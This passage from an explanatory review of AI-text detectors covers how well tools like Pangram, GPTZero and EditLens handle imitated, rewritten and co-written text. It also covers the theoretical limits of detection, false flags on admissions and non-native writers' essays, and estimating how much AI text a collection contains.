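Ren and colleagues propose a way to shorten the wait. A website or university receives many texts at once, and AI texts from the same new model resemble one another, so a detector can learn from the batch it is checking even though nobody has labelled it. This is called test-time adaptation. In one version, the developers start with texts that are known to be human and a batch of unlabelled texts:

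1. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the batch.
2. Estimate what share of the batch is human, based on how many of its texts score like the known human ones.
3. Set aside that share of the batch, taking the texts that look most human, and treat the rest as AI text.
4. Retrain the classifier on the known human texts and the supposed AI texts, then go back to step 2.

The method needs no labelled text from the new model. In the tests on abstract sentences, it detected text from unfamiliar models about as well as a classifier trained on labelled text from the model being detected, and sometimes better. A second version, which also used labelled text from older models, did about as well.

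Both versions depend on the human texts in the batch resembling the known ones. If a university used published articles as its known human texts, its students' essays would differ from those articles for reasons unrelated to AI, and step 3 could count many of the essays as AI text. A small class is also a poor batch because it may contain few or no AI texts. Ren and colleagues judged each sentence at a threshold of 0.5, so their results don't show how much AI text the method would catch at an FPR of 0.1%.

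## What happens when AI text is edited, imitates a writer or is mixed with human text?

Pangram 3.3.2 missed almost no text that a model wrote from a short prompt, but it missed about a third of the abstracts that models had rewritten from human originals. Users often ask for such rewriting. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to change text the user supplied. Other users ask for a particular writer's style, or run a model's output through a second program that rewords it.

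### Imitating a writer

Epoch AI showed a language model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the model's choice. It did this for 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From each imitation it then derived a plain prompt on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and gave that to the same model without examples. This produced 297 pairs of passages of about 500 words. The two passages in a pair share a model and a topic, so any difference in detection comes mainly from the examples. These are the shares that each detector missed:

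| Detector | Plain prompt | Imitation, all | Blogs | Fiction | Scientific writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

Pangram missed 30 imitations and GPTZero missed 32, a difference too small to favor either. Originality.ai missed 53 and was the only one to flag human passages as AI-written (19 of 495, mostly fiction).

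Pangram missed one in 99 AI passages that imitated a writer's fiction, but a quarter of those that imitated scientific writing. Gemini's scientific passages were the hardest to detect. Pangram missed 16 of the 33, though with such a small sample the 95% interval is 31% to 66%. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Olivier Las Vergnas, an emeritus professor at Paris Nanterre University, suggests that fewer differences remain between human and AI text in science because researchers revise their drafts toward the norms of their field and models follow the same norms. That would also fit Pangram's poor results on abstracts and proofs.

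Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss because a model had written every word. Counting it as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate to 6.1% and GPTZero's to 8.8%. Neither detector labeled any of the 495 human passages "Mixed", so the change would have added no false positives in this test, though it did add some on the admissions essays.

Thorat and Caines had found the same weakness in 2025. Existing detectors struggled badly on their collection of AI texts written from human examples, though Pangram did much better than the rest. Thorat and Caines also fine-tuned 18 small language models, each on one kind of writing, such as reviews or essays. Detectors, even classifiers trained on the collection itself, caught less of these models' output than of the original models' output. RAID contains neither kind of text. According to Thorat and Caines, its creators left out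 prompts with examples because they considered such prompts unrealistic.

### Rewriting a person's text and rewriting a model's text

A model can rewrite something a person wrote, or something a model wrote. Perrone and Romano built their benchmark, ARB, to measure the two separately. They took 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, divided equally between news articles, stories from Reddit and general web pages. Four small open-weight models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, each produced three texts for every human one:

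- a new text on the same topic,
- a rewrite of the human text that kept its meaning and approximate length,
- a rewrite of the model's own new text, under similar instructions.

Each detector faced all three kinds against the same human texts, with the threshold at an FPR of 1%:

| Detector | New AI text caught | AI rewrites of AI text caught | AI rewrites of human text caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
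| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

These detectors' detection rates fell by 2 to 13 percentage points when AI text was passed through the same model a second time, and by 55 to 78 points when the model rewrote a human text. Two older classifiers caught less than 3% of all the AI text. Sampling error is small compared with the drop on rewritten human text, where the 95% interval for Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate is 26% to 35%.

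The human draft may not explain the whole gap, because the models also changed human texts more than they changed their own. The average edit distance was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for AI texts, on a scale where 0 means no change. Perrone and Romano therefore don't claim that the draft's origin causes the difference. Other research supports the idea that origin matters, because language models asked to rewrite a text change AI text less than human text. Some detectors use this difference as their signal.

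ARB includes no commercial detector and no large model, so its percentages are weak evidence of how well Pangram performs on text from a 2026 chatbot. ARB's main lesson is that a detector's high score on text written from a prompt can't be assumed to hold for human drafts that a model has reworded.

Detectors miss more AI text when a different program from the one that wrote it paraphrases it repeatedly. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) put AI news passages of about 300 tokens through several rounds of automatic paraphrasing. At an FPR of 1%, the share of passages caught by OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector fell from 100% to 60%, and the share caught by a watermark detector fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. For Llama 2 text, five rounds cut the detection rate of a simple probability-based detector from 99% to 48%, but that of the RoBERTa detector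 only from 65% to 52%.

Later results vary widely. Perrone and Romano cite a 2025 system that cut RADAR's accuracy from 90.0% to 45.4% by using the detector's own score to choose among paraphrases. That is worse than guessing if half of the texts were human. In the eight-language benchmark, mDeBERTa caught only about 36% of paraphrased texts. By contrast, The Decoder reports Pangram's figure that version 4 still catches AI content 98.83% of the time across 13 common "humanizers". The 1.17% it misses is more than three times the company's overall miss rate of 0.34%. Pangram 4 has an output for traces of such tools, so the company must have trained on examples of them. A detector's resistance to paraphrasing seems to depend heavily on whether its developers trained it on similar rewrites, and users usually can't find out which ones they used.

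### Why two labels don't fit co-written text

ARB counts a rewritten human text as a miss if the detector labels it human, though a student who wrote the original might consider that label correct. The labels "human" and "AI" don't cover this case, and Thai and colleagues explain why by comparing two ways of mixing human and AI text.

In a patchwork text, which Thai and colleagues call heterogeneous, a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. Each word has one author, so a detector can in principle mark where the AI text begins. In a blended text, which they call homogeneous, a model rewords a paragraph that a person wrote. Every sentence combines the person's ideas with the model's wording, so there is no boundary to find. Labelling each word "human" or "AI" would be meaningless, even if the model had replaced every word with a synonym.

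Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one professor bans all AI help and another allows proofreading but bans generated essays. Thai and colleagues tuned the threshold of a 2025 version of Pangram, which was trained on two labels, for each rule. The best threshold for separating human text from text with any AI involvement was 0.001, with 80.7% accuracy. The best threshold for separating fully generated text from everything else was 0.998, with 92.3% accuracy. On human texts that models had polished to increasing degrees, almost all of Pangram's scores were close to 0 or 1, which left hardly any intermediate scores for a professor who tolerates some editing to use.

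Some detectors add a third label, "mixed", which covers both texts in which a model only corrected the spelling and texts that a model rewrote from start to finish.

### Scoring the degree of editing

EditLens scores the amount of AI editing in a text from 0 to 1. In its training data, a text that differed from its original by less than 0.03 on the embedding measure kept the label "human", so a few corrected typos don't make a text AI-edited.

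To compare it with detectors that return labels, Thai and colleagues set two thresholds and sorted texts into three groups. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram, 2025 version | 76.4% | 43.2% | 89.0% |
| GPTZero | 77.3% | 50.9% | 89.8% |
| EditLens | 90.4% | 86.8% | 94.1% |

Nearly all of the gain is in identifying edited text and distinguishing human text from it. EditLens had an advantage because its test texts came from the same sources and the same three commercial models as its training texts. Its average F1 over the three groups fell from 90.4% to 86.6% on emails and 85.0% on text from Llama 3.3, neither of which was in its training data. F1 also doesn't show how many human texts a strict threshold would flag.

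Thai and colleagues ran several smaller experiments to test whether the score follows AI involvement or just any editing. One AI edit of a human text raised the score by 0.38 on average, while one AI edit of an AI text lowered it by 0.05. When human experts edited AI text, the score fell in 88.9% of documents, by an average of 0.33, though the drop varied widely. When texts went through five AI edits in a row, the average score rose with each edit. The researchers also applied nine standard commands from the writing assistant Grammarly to human texts, producing 1,768 samples. "Fix any mistakes" led to the lowest scores, and the commands to summarize or add detail led to the highest.

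It is less clear what the classifier detects in edited text than in generated text. The 14 simple style features that Shan and colleagues measured show a consistent profile for AI writers but not for AI editors. However, "notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human ones, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" 6 times. EditLens takes the words themselves as input, so it can use these differences, which the 14 features don't measure.

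A single score doesn't show how the editing is distributed across a text. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates its overall score by multiplying scope, the share of the text that AI edited, by intensity, how strongly AI edited it. An essay in which a model completely rewrote one paragraph in five and an essay in which it lightly edited every sentence, at an intensity of 0.2, would both score 0.2, though a teacher might react to them very differently. MixDetect therefore scores each word before calculating the overall score. Its overall scores rank texts much as EditLens does (the rank correlations are 0.91 and 0.94), so the word scores add detail without changing the total much.

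Pangram turned EditLens into a product. The version that Emi and colleagues describe estimates the level of AI involvement and converts it into one of four labels, from "Human-Written" through two grades of AI assistance to "Fully AI-Generated". Pangram 4 handles blended text with a 15-step scale and patchwork text with labels for individual tokens. However, its document label is "mixed" both for an essay in which a model lightly reworked every sentence and for one that is half human-written and half generated. Readers can distinguish the two only by the labels on individual passages.

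### The same words from different work

Las Vergnas objects to schools using any such score, however fine-grained, to judge intellectual work, and imagines two researchers. One has a language model construct an argument and accepts the result without checking it. The other develops the same argument in a long critical exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up, and the final texts happen to be identical. Any detector must give both texts the same score, even if it uses more labels or smaller segments.

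In November 2025 Pangram published its scores for the peer reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and reviewers looked up their own. One had written reviews in Chinese and had GPT translate them. Pangram labelled one of these lightly edited, two moderately edited and two heavily edited. The reviewer was not surprised, but maintained that they had reviewed the papers responsibly. Another reviewer had used language models to smooth the English, and Pangram labelled all of their reviews human.

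Thai and colleagues state a narrower aim, which partly answers the objection. They want to predict how much the text changed, and they write that their "objective is not to attribute authorship". On this reading, a high score for a translated review is correct because a model chose the English words, and anyone who treats the score as a measure of effort is mistaken. I find nothing in Las Vergnas's example that contradicts this.

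 The example does show that the narrower aim leaves a school without an answer if its real question is who did the thinking.

Even as a measure of wording, the score is an estimate. The detector sees the edited text *y* but not the draft *x*, so the best it can do is to return

the average of Δ(*x*, *y*) over all drafts *x* that could have led to *y*, weighted by how likely each one is,

where Δ is the distance between draft and edited text. Suppose three-quarters of the drafts behind a certain paragraph were already good and moved by only 0.1, and the rest were poor and moved by 0.7. The ideal score is 0.25, which is wrong for every one of these writers.

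Las Vergnas also reports trials that the narrower aim doesn't cover. Pangram's AI score for an English text by a language model fell from 89% to 65% or 79% when the paragraphs were reordered without changing any sentences. The score for Las Vergnas's own article rose from 10% to 23% after a few of ChatGPT's suggestions, then fell to 17% after typographical corrections. Las Vergnas says that these few runs on a few texts are not a benchmark and are compatible with high accuracy overall. They suggest, though, that a teacher shouldn't read much into a difference of ten or twenty points.

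### A limit on every detector

Better training can't remove every error, because people and models sometimes write the same thing. Sadasivan and colleagues were the first to express this as a limit on AI-text detectors. Write *h*(*t*) for the probability that a human source produces the text *t*, and *m*(*t*) for the probability that an AI source does. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts, and

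TPR − FPR = the sum of *m*(*t*) − *h*(*t*) over all flagged texts.

Flagging a text adds to this sum if AI produces it more often than people do, and subtracts from it otherwise. The sum is therefore largest when the detector flags exactly the texts with *m*(*t*) > *h*(*t*). That largest value is the total variation distance, TV, so for any detector and any threshold

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

If TV is 0.1, no detector can catch more than 11% of AI texts at an FPR of 1%, and none can have an AUROC above ½ + TV − TV²/2, or about 0.6. Even when TV is large, the best detector may fall short of these limits. In the earlier example with four kinds of text, TV is 0.85, so the limit on TPR is 86% at an FPR of 1%, but the best test reaches only 70%.

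Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models improve, because better models imitate human writing more closely and so reduce TV. They call the true distance extremely challenging to estimate, and their evidence is modest. In one experiment, larger networks came closer to an artificial source of three-token texts. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text, but the researchers had replaced each token with one of five group labels to make the calculation possible. This discards every difference within a group, which can shrink the distance but never increase it, so the true distance may be far larger.

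GPT-2 was trained only to continue web text. Chat models receive further training that gives their writing distinctive habits, and in the RAID benchmark their text was easier to detect than text from models without that training. A more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily write more like a human.

Combined with test results, the formula gives a minimum distance between AI and human text, because total variation distance (TV) is at least TPR − FPR for any detector. Pangram caught all 297 plainly prompted passages in Epoch AI's test and flagged none of the 495 human ones, so TV for those two sources is probably above 0.98. For Gemini's imitations of scientists, Pangram caught 17 of 33, which gives a minimum of only about 0.5. Tests can't give a maximum, because a better detector might exist. On mathematical proofs, for example, a specially trained classifier caught 88% and Pangram 4 caught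 66%.

### Longer texts and more of them

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that TV rises with the amount of text. As a simplified example, suppose some feature appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, independently from sentence to sentence. TV is then 0.1 for one sentence, about 0.4 for 25 sentences (roughly a 500-word essay), 0.69 for 101 and above 0.99 for 1,001. Detection at a low FPR takes even more text. With 101 sentences, the best possible detector catches only a little over a third of AI texts at an FPR of 1%.

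One paper proves that as long as the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is above zero, enough independent samples can bring a detector's AUROC as close to 1 as desired. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples it. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source together, compared with 0.73 for a single text.

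The proof applies better to a social media account with hundreds of posts than to a student with one essay. It also assumes that the samples are independent. Sentences on the same topic resemble each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues show in a second theorem that such dependence raises the number of samples needed. A student's essays aren't independent samples of human writing as a whole either, because they share one author's style.

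Editing can also remove the advantage of having a longer text to test. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* models a text in which an editor replaces each of the language model's tokens, with some probability, with any token they choose. Below a certain replacement rate, a suitable test's errors shrink toward zero as the text gets longer. At or above that rate, the right replacements make the AI text statistically identical to some human writer's, so a longer text doesn't help.

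The critical rate is 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the largest ratio of the model's probability for a token to that of the human writer it most resembles. If the model gives every token at most twice that writer's probability, replacing half of the tokens in the right way is enough. If the ratio is ten, 90% must be replaced. This is a worst case that assumes an editor who knows both sources perfectly. *r* can't be calculated for real writers because nobody has their exact token probabilities.

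## How often are real writers falsely flagged, and which ones?

The best way to count false flags is to run a detector on writing from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people used language models to write essays before then, so nearly every flag on an older text is an error.

The most useful test of this kind is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel. They obtained 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025, each with five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline was December 1, one day after ChatGPT's release, so the first three cycles serve as a control. The researchers ran GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 on every essay. These are the shares of applicants with at least one flagged essay:

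| Cycle | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | GPTZero, "AI" or "Mixed" | Pangram, "AI" | Pangram, "AI" or "Mixed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 43.2% | 17.4% | 47.1% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 75.6% | 45.9% | 63.0% |

In the first three cycles, GPTZero's strictest label falsely flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram's "AI" label falsely flagged 0.3%. The rates per essay were 0.1% to 0.3% for GPTZero and at most 0.1% for Pangram.

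Counting "Mixed" labels raises Pangram's rate to between 6% and 12% of applicants. From 2023 on, the program banned any use of generative AI, so an admissions officer who wanted to enforce the ban would have had reason to count them. (The program did not screen essays with detectors.)

Very few of the later flags with GPTZero's strictest label can be false, but more of Pangram's could be if "Mixed" labels count as flags. Suppose Pangram still flags 11.9% of applicants who use no AI, as it did in 2022. In 2023, 52.9% of all applicants were unflagged. If none of them used AI, non-users made up 60% of applicants (52.9% ÷ 88.1%), which is the highest possible share. Pangram would then have falsely flagged at most 7% of all applicants, or 15% of those it flagged. By 2025, at most 8% of flagged applicants could have been falsely flagged, because fewer applicants were unflagged.

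### What old essays can't show

Isley and colleagues measured only false positives. They could not estimate how many AI essays the detectors missed, because nobody knows which of the essays from 2023 to 2025 were written by a model.

It also assumes that people still write as they did before ChatGPT. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day may pick up its phrases, and the false positive rate on their writing could be higher than tests on old essays show. Rates can shift even within the control period. Pangram labeled 6.3% of applicants "AI" or "Mixed" in 2020 and 11.9% in 2022, a difference far too large for chance. Some applicants in 2022 may have used earlier AI writing tools, or applicants may have written differently that year. The study can't separate these explanations. A school that calibrated a detector on its 2020 essays would have underestimated how many applicants it would flag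 in 2022.

Application essays to a medical school provide a second control. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) ran GPTZero on 6,000 essays, half from the 2021–22 cycle and half from 2023–24. They used GPTZero's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the whole essay, rather than its labels. This probability was below 50% for 2.7% of the 2021–22 essays and 12.3% of the 2023–24 essays.

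The 2.7% rate is about twice GPTZero's rate on the master's essays when "Mixed" labels count as flags. The cutoff is somewhat looser, since a text can be labeled "human" with a probability of 45% if the other two labels are less likely. Spies and colleagues expected "human" probabilities near 100% for the earlier essays, but the median was 83%.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence that detectors treat some groups unfairly comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023). In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, they ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

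Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, which is lower when a text's words are more predictable. People with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, and the TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To test this explanation, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

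Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that the experiment counts texts revised by a model as human. This weakens the result for the American essays, where the detectors may have been flagging ChatGPT's wording. The objection doesn't explain why detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT revised them.

The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which Liang and colleagues point out. The samples are small, and most of the seven detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure predictability. The two groups of writers differed in age, task and topic as well as native language.

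Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this last problem by comparing each text with a revised version of itself. They had 135,389 manuscripts by non-native academics, along with the versions that native-speaking editors at Wordvice, an editing company, had produced. One of the three researchers works there. The company's rules forbid editors to let AI rewrite text. On the documents from 2018 to 2022, five of the 13 open detectors they tested gave these false positive rates:

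| Detector | Original manuscript | After professional editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

After editing, MAGE flagged fewer manuscripts but Fast-DetectGPT flagged more, so imperfect English probably doesn't explain Fast-DetectGPT's flags. It may have flagged more because editors replace unusual phrasing with standard phrases, which makes the text more predictable. The effect of a writer's English on a score therefore depends on the detector and the kind of writing.

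The highest rates aren't evidence of bias against non-native writers either. RoBERTa flagged 93% of these manuscripts, but it also flagged 95% of the novels, news and reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test. Park and colleagues used each detector's default settings, and some of those thresholds are unsuitable for academic prose, whoever wrote it. They also had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

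The perplexity explanation may not carry over to other languages. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native speakers of Czech had higher entropy on average than those by native speakers, meaning that a language model was less certain of the next word. Liang and colleagues found the opposite in English.

### Do current products still have this problem?

Pangram has published by far the largest tests on learners' essays. Emi ran its detector on four public collections, all of which the company says it kept out of training:

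| Collection | Essays | False flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELLIPSE (grades 8 to 12) | 3,907 | 0 |
| ICNALE (students at Asian universities) | 5,600 | 1 |
| PELIC | 15,423 | 7 |
| TOEFL essays from the 2023 study | 91 | 0 |
| Total | 25,021 | 8 |

This is a false positive rate of 0.032%, or about one essay in 3,100, with a 95% interval of 0.014% to 0.063%. It is very likely higher than Pangram's general rate of 0.01%, since a detector with that rate would make eight or more errors on these essays only about 0.4% of the time. Emi, however, writes that it is not significantly higher. The difference may come from the type of text, as the general rate covers more than student essays. The rate for these essays is about 2,000 times lower than the 61% from 2023.

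Emi credits the training data. Pangram trains on informal writing, English pages from foreign websites, and text in many languages. Some of the prompts for its AI texts ask for the style of a non-native speaker, which keeps the classifier from treating that style as evidence of either human or AI writing. Emi also cites a 2024 study by ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE. ETS trained simple detectors on features that included perplexity and found no bias against non-native writers on about 2,000 essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. If that holds more widely, using perplexity causes less bias against non-native writers when the training set includes enough of their writing.

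The evidence for other products is thinner. Emi and Spero report that GPTZero's updated model of October 2023 flagged one of the 91 TOEFL essays as AI (1.1%), or seven (7.7%) if its "Possible AI content" label counts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI text to schools, reported after the 2023 study that its false positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Emi gives Turnitin's rates on longer texts as 1.4% for non-native and 1.3% for native writers, compared with 0.02% and 0.00% for Pangram. At a rate of 1.4%, a school with 9,000 human essays would see 126 false flags.

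Independent evidence on the commercial products comes mainly from the master's applications. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero falsely flagged international applicants, or people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS, more often than others. But that test can't rule out a moderate difference, because it included few false flags. The standard errors in the paper imply roughly 3,900 applicants in the control cycles, so GPTZero's strictest label falsely flagged only about 30 people. About half of the applicants came from universities abroad. If they were twice as likely to be falsely flagged, they would make up about 20 of the 30, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time even if there were no difference. Pangram's "AI" label flagged only about a dozen people, too few to compare groups. Applicants to a competitive master's program also write better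 English than most learners.

Spies and colleagues did find a gap, but only in the 2023–24 cycle, when GPTZero's probability of human authorship was about nine percentage points lower for essays by applicants who weren't US citizens than for essays by citizens. They note that these applicants may have used AI more, or that GPTZero may misjudge their English. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant among applicants with all three essays in the sample. The researchers could separate the two explanations by making the same comparison in the 2021–22 cycle, which included 84 applicants who weren't citizens.

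In 2025, GPTZero gave its strictest label to at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants to the master's program, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. The two groups had similar false positive rates before ChatGPT, so most of this gap must come from greater use of AI by international applicants. A school whose detector flags foreign students more often therefore can't conclude from that alone that the detector is biased.

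A much higher figure is still being cited. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experimental studies, and calculates that non-native students are about 17 times as likely to be falsely accused. No result for current versions of Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin comes close to 55.7%, so the figure can't describe those products. It may describe older or free detectors, which schools can still find online. The 2023 findings are a good reason to test a detector on learners' essays before using it if its maker has published no results on such essays.

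No comparable measurements exist for autistic writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes the evidence that people and detectors mistake their writing for AI text as anecdotal. Low perplexity is well documented in learners' English, but nobody has shown the same for autistic people's writing. Testing a detector on essays that autistic students wrote before ChatGPT would show how often it falsely flags them.

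### Poems, lists and templates

The kind of text can matter more than the writer's background. Pangram's model cards list false positive rates for twelve types of human text. These are the rates for some of them in version 3.1, the one that Isley and colleagues used, and in version 3.3, which followed four months later:

| Type of text | Texts in the 3.3 test | Pangram 3.1 | Pangram 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
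| Poetry | 12,769 | 3.50% | 0.49% |
| Academic writing, machine-translated | 600 | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| How-to articles | 166,194 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| Recipes | 22,421 | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| News | 100,199 | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Academic writing in English | 62,971 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Long creative writing | 10,495 | 0.00% | 0.01% |

Poems have by far the highest false positive rate in both versions, but they differ from the intended input given in the model cards, which is long samples in complete sentences. The rate for machine-translated papers comes from a single false positive, so translation may make no difference.

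Both cards also warn of more false positives on bullet-point lists, instructions and technical manuals, tables of contents, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations, but give no rates for most of these. In testing, version 3.3 flagged only 0.01% of 11,652 pages of technical documentation from Amazon's cloud service, which seems inconsistent with the warning about manuals. Masrour and colleagues advise removing headers, footers and instructions before checking a text.

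Isley and colleagues converted the master's essays to plain text and removed formatting marks, headers and any essay questions that applicants had copied in. This changed the detector's verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which went from AI to not AI. Some of the 865 may have been AI essays that the detector then missed, since most of the flags came after ChatGPT's release. But a teacher who uploads a file with the assignment sheet still attached may get a different verdict from one who pastes in only the student's paragraphs.

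Famous old texts, such as much-quoted speeches, can be as predictable to language models as the Declaration of Independence because the models have nearly memorized them. Classifiers trained on old books labelled as human can learn to classify such prose correctly, and the commercial detectors flagged very few of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's test. A false flag on a famous text is poor evidence of how often a detector flags students' essays, because no language model has memorized those.

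### What a false flag costs the writer

Pangram warns in its model cards that false accusations can cause "reputational damage, emotional trauma, and other undue harm". Accused students also have difficulty defending themselves, because an AI detector returns a label or a score, whereas a plagiarism checker identifies a source that anyone can compare with the student's text.

Suspicion can harm a writer even without a formal accusation. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate the quality of up to 100 essays each and to guess whether a person or an AI had written them. The officers guessed better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.70, but GPTZero classified as human nearly a third of the essays they suspected were AI-written.

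The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. They rated both quality and suspicion on six-point scales, and each step toward "very likely AI" went with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, or about half a point over the whole scale. The researchers adjusted for the essay's measured quality, the applicant's background and GPTZero's verdict. GPTZero's verdict had no measurable effect once they accounted for suspicion, so a person whose own prose sounds like a chatbot's would lose about as much as someone who used one. The estimate is rough because there were only five officers, and they may have noticed faults that the quality measure missed.

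At the medical school, GPTZero's estimated probability of AI writing had no significant link to interviews or admissions. Spies and colleagues still advise schools against running detectors on individual applications, partly because the errors could harm English learners.

Liang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that non-native writers might, paradoxically, have to use ChatGPT to enrich their vocabulary to avoid being flagged for using it. With newer classifiers this would probably backfire, because developers now train them on AI-edited text. Emi acknowledges that English learners are more likely to use ChatGPT to improve their writing, and that Pangram does flag text that has had enough of this help.

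Teachers can also add bias by choosing whose work to check. Emi warns that an educator who distrusts English learners may run the detector on their essays more often. If a teacher checks all of one student's essays and a quarter of another's, the first student faces about four times the risk of a false flag, even if the detector has the same false positive rate for both.

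## What can a flag be used for?

People use detectors to judge single documents and to estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written. Far more errors are acceptable when estimating, because that requires knowing how many flags are false but not which ones.

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 8% flags 12% of a collection. If π is the base rate, then

flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

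and rearranging gives

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The estimated share of AI text here is 4/72, or 5.6%. Among 1,000 texts, about 56 would be AI-written, and the detector would flag about 44 of those along with 76 human texts. Nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, so they would be useless as evidence against any single author, but the estimated share would still be right.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It fails when the TPR equals the FPR, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, because the flagged share is then the same whatever the mix of texts. Even when the two rates are far apart, small mistakes in them matter. In the example, a flagged share of 12% would mean 2.9% AI text if the FPR were really 10%, and 8.1% if it were 6%. Many published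 confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, most of the usual methods treat the two error rates as known exactly, and the one that Rogan and Gladen proposed, which doesn't, performs poorly.

### Papers, newspapers and novels

In October 2025 arXiv, a server where scientists post papers, stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing AI-generated submissions but no figures. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, checked the claim on titles and abstracts with two methods, Alpha and Pangram. Alpha finds the mix of human and AI text that best explains the adjectives in a whole group of papers, without judging individual papers. For review papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share was close to zero, it estimated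 13.1%. Elazar and Antoniak corrected Alpha's later estimates with the formula above, assuming a TPR of 100%, which lowered the 2025 estimate for reviews from about 38% to 28.2%. Pangram flagged none of the old papers, so they left its 2025 figure of 43.3% uncorrected.

The two methods differ by 15 percentage points, so neither figure is precise. Both find AI text in a larger share of reviews than of other papers. But other papers outnumber reviews by nearly 12 to 1, so the number containing AI text is still roughly six to eight times the number of reviews that do. A ban on reviews therefore misses most of the problem, and Elazar and Antoniak could show this without accusing any author. Their measure is narrower than "AI papers", though. When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them.

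Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them AI or mixed. False positives can explain little of that share, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) from before ChatGPT. Misses matter more, because the corrected share would be 9.2% with a TPR of 98% but 12.9% with a TPR of 70%. Emi and Spero of Pangram co-authored the study.

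In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 20% of 14,419 self-published novels had more than 25% detected AI text. Their conclusions about the market held when they changed the 25% cutoff.

### Five million web pages

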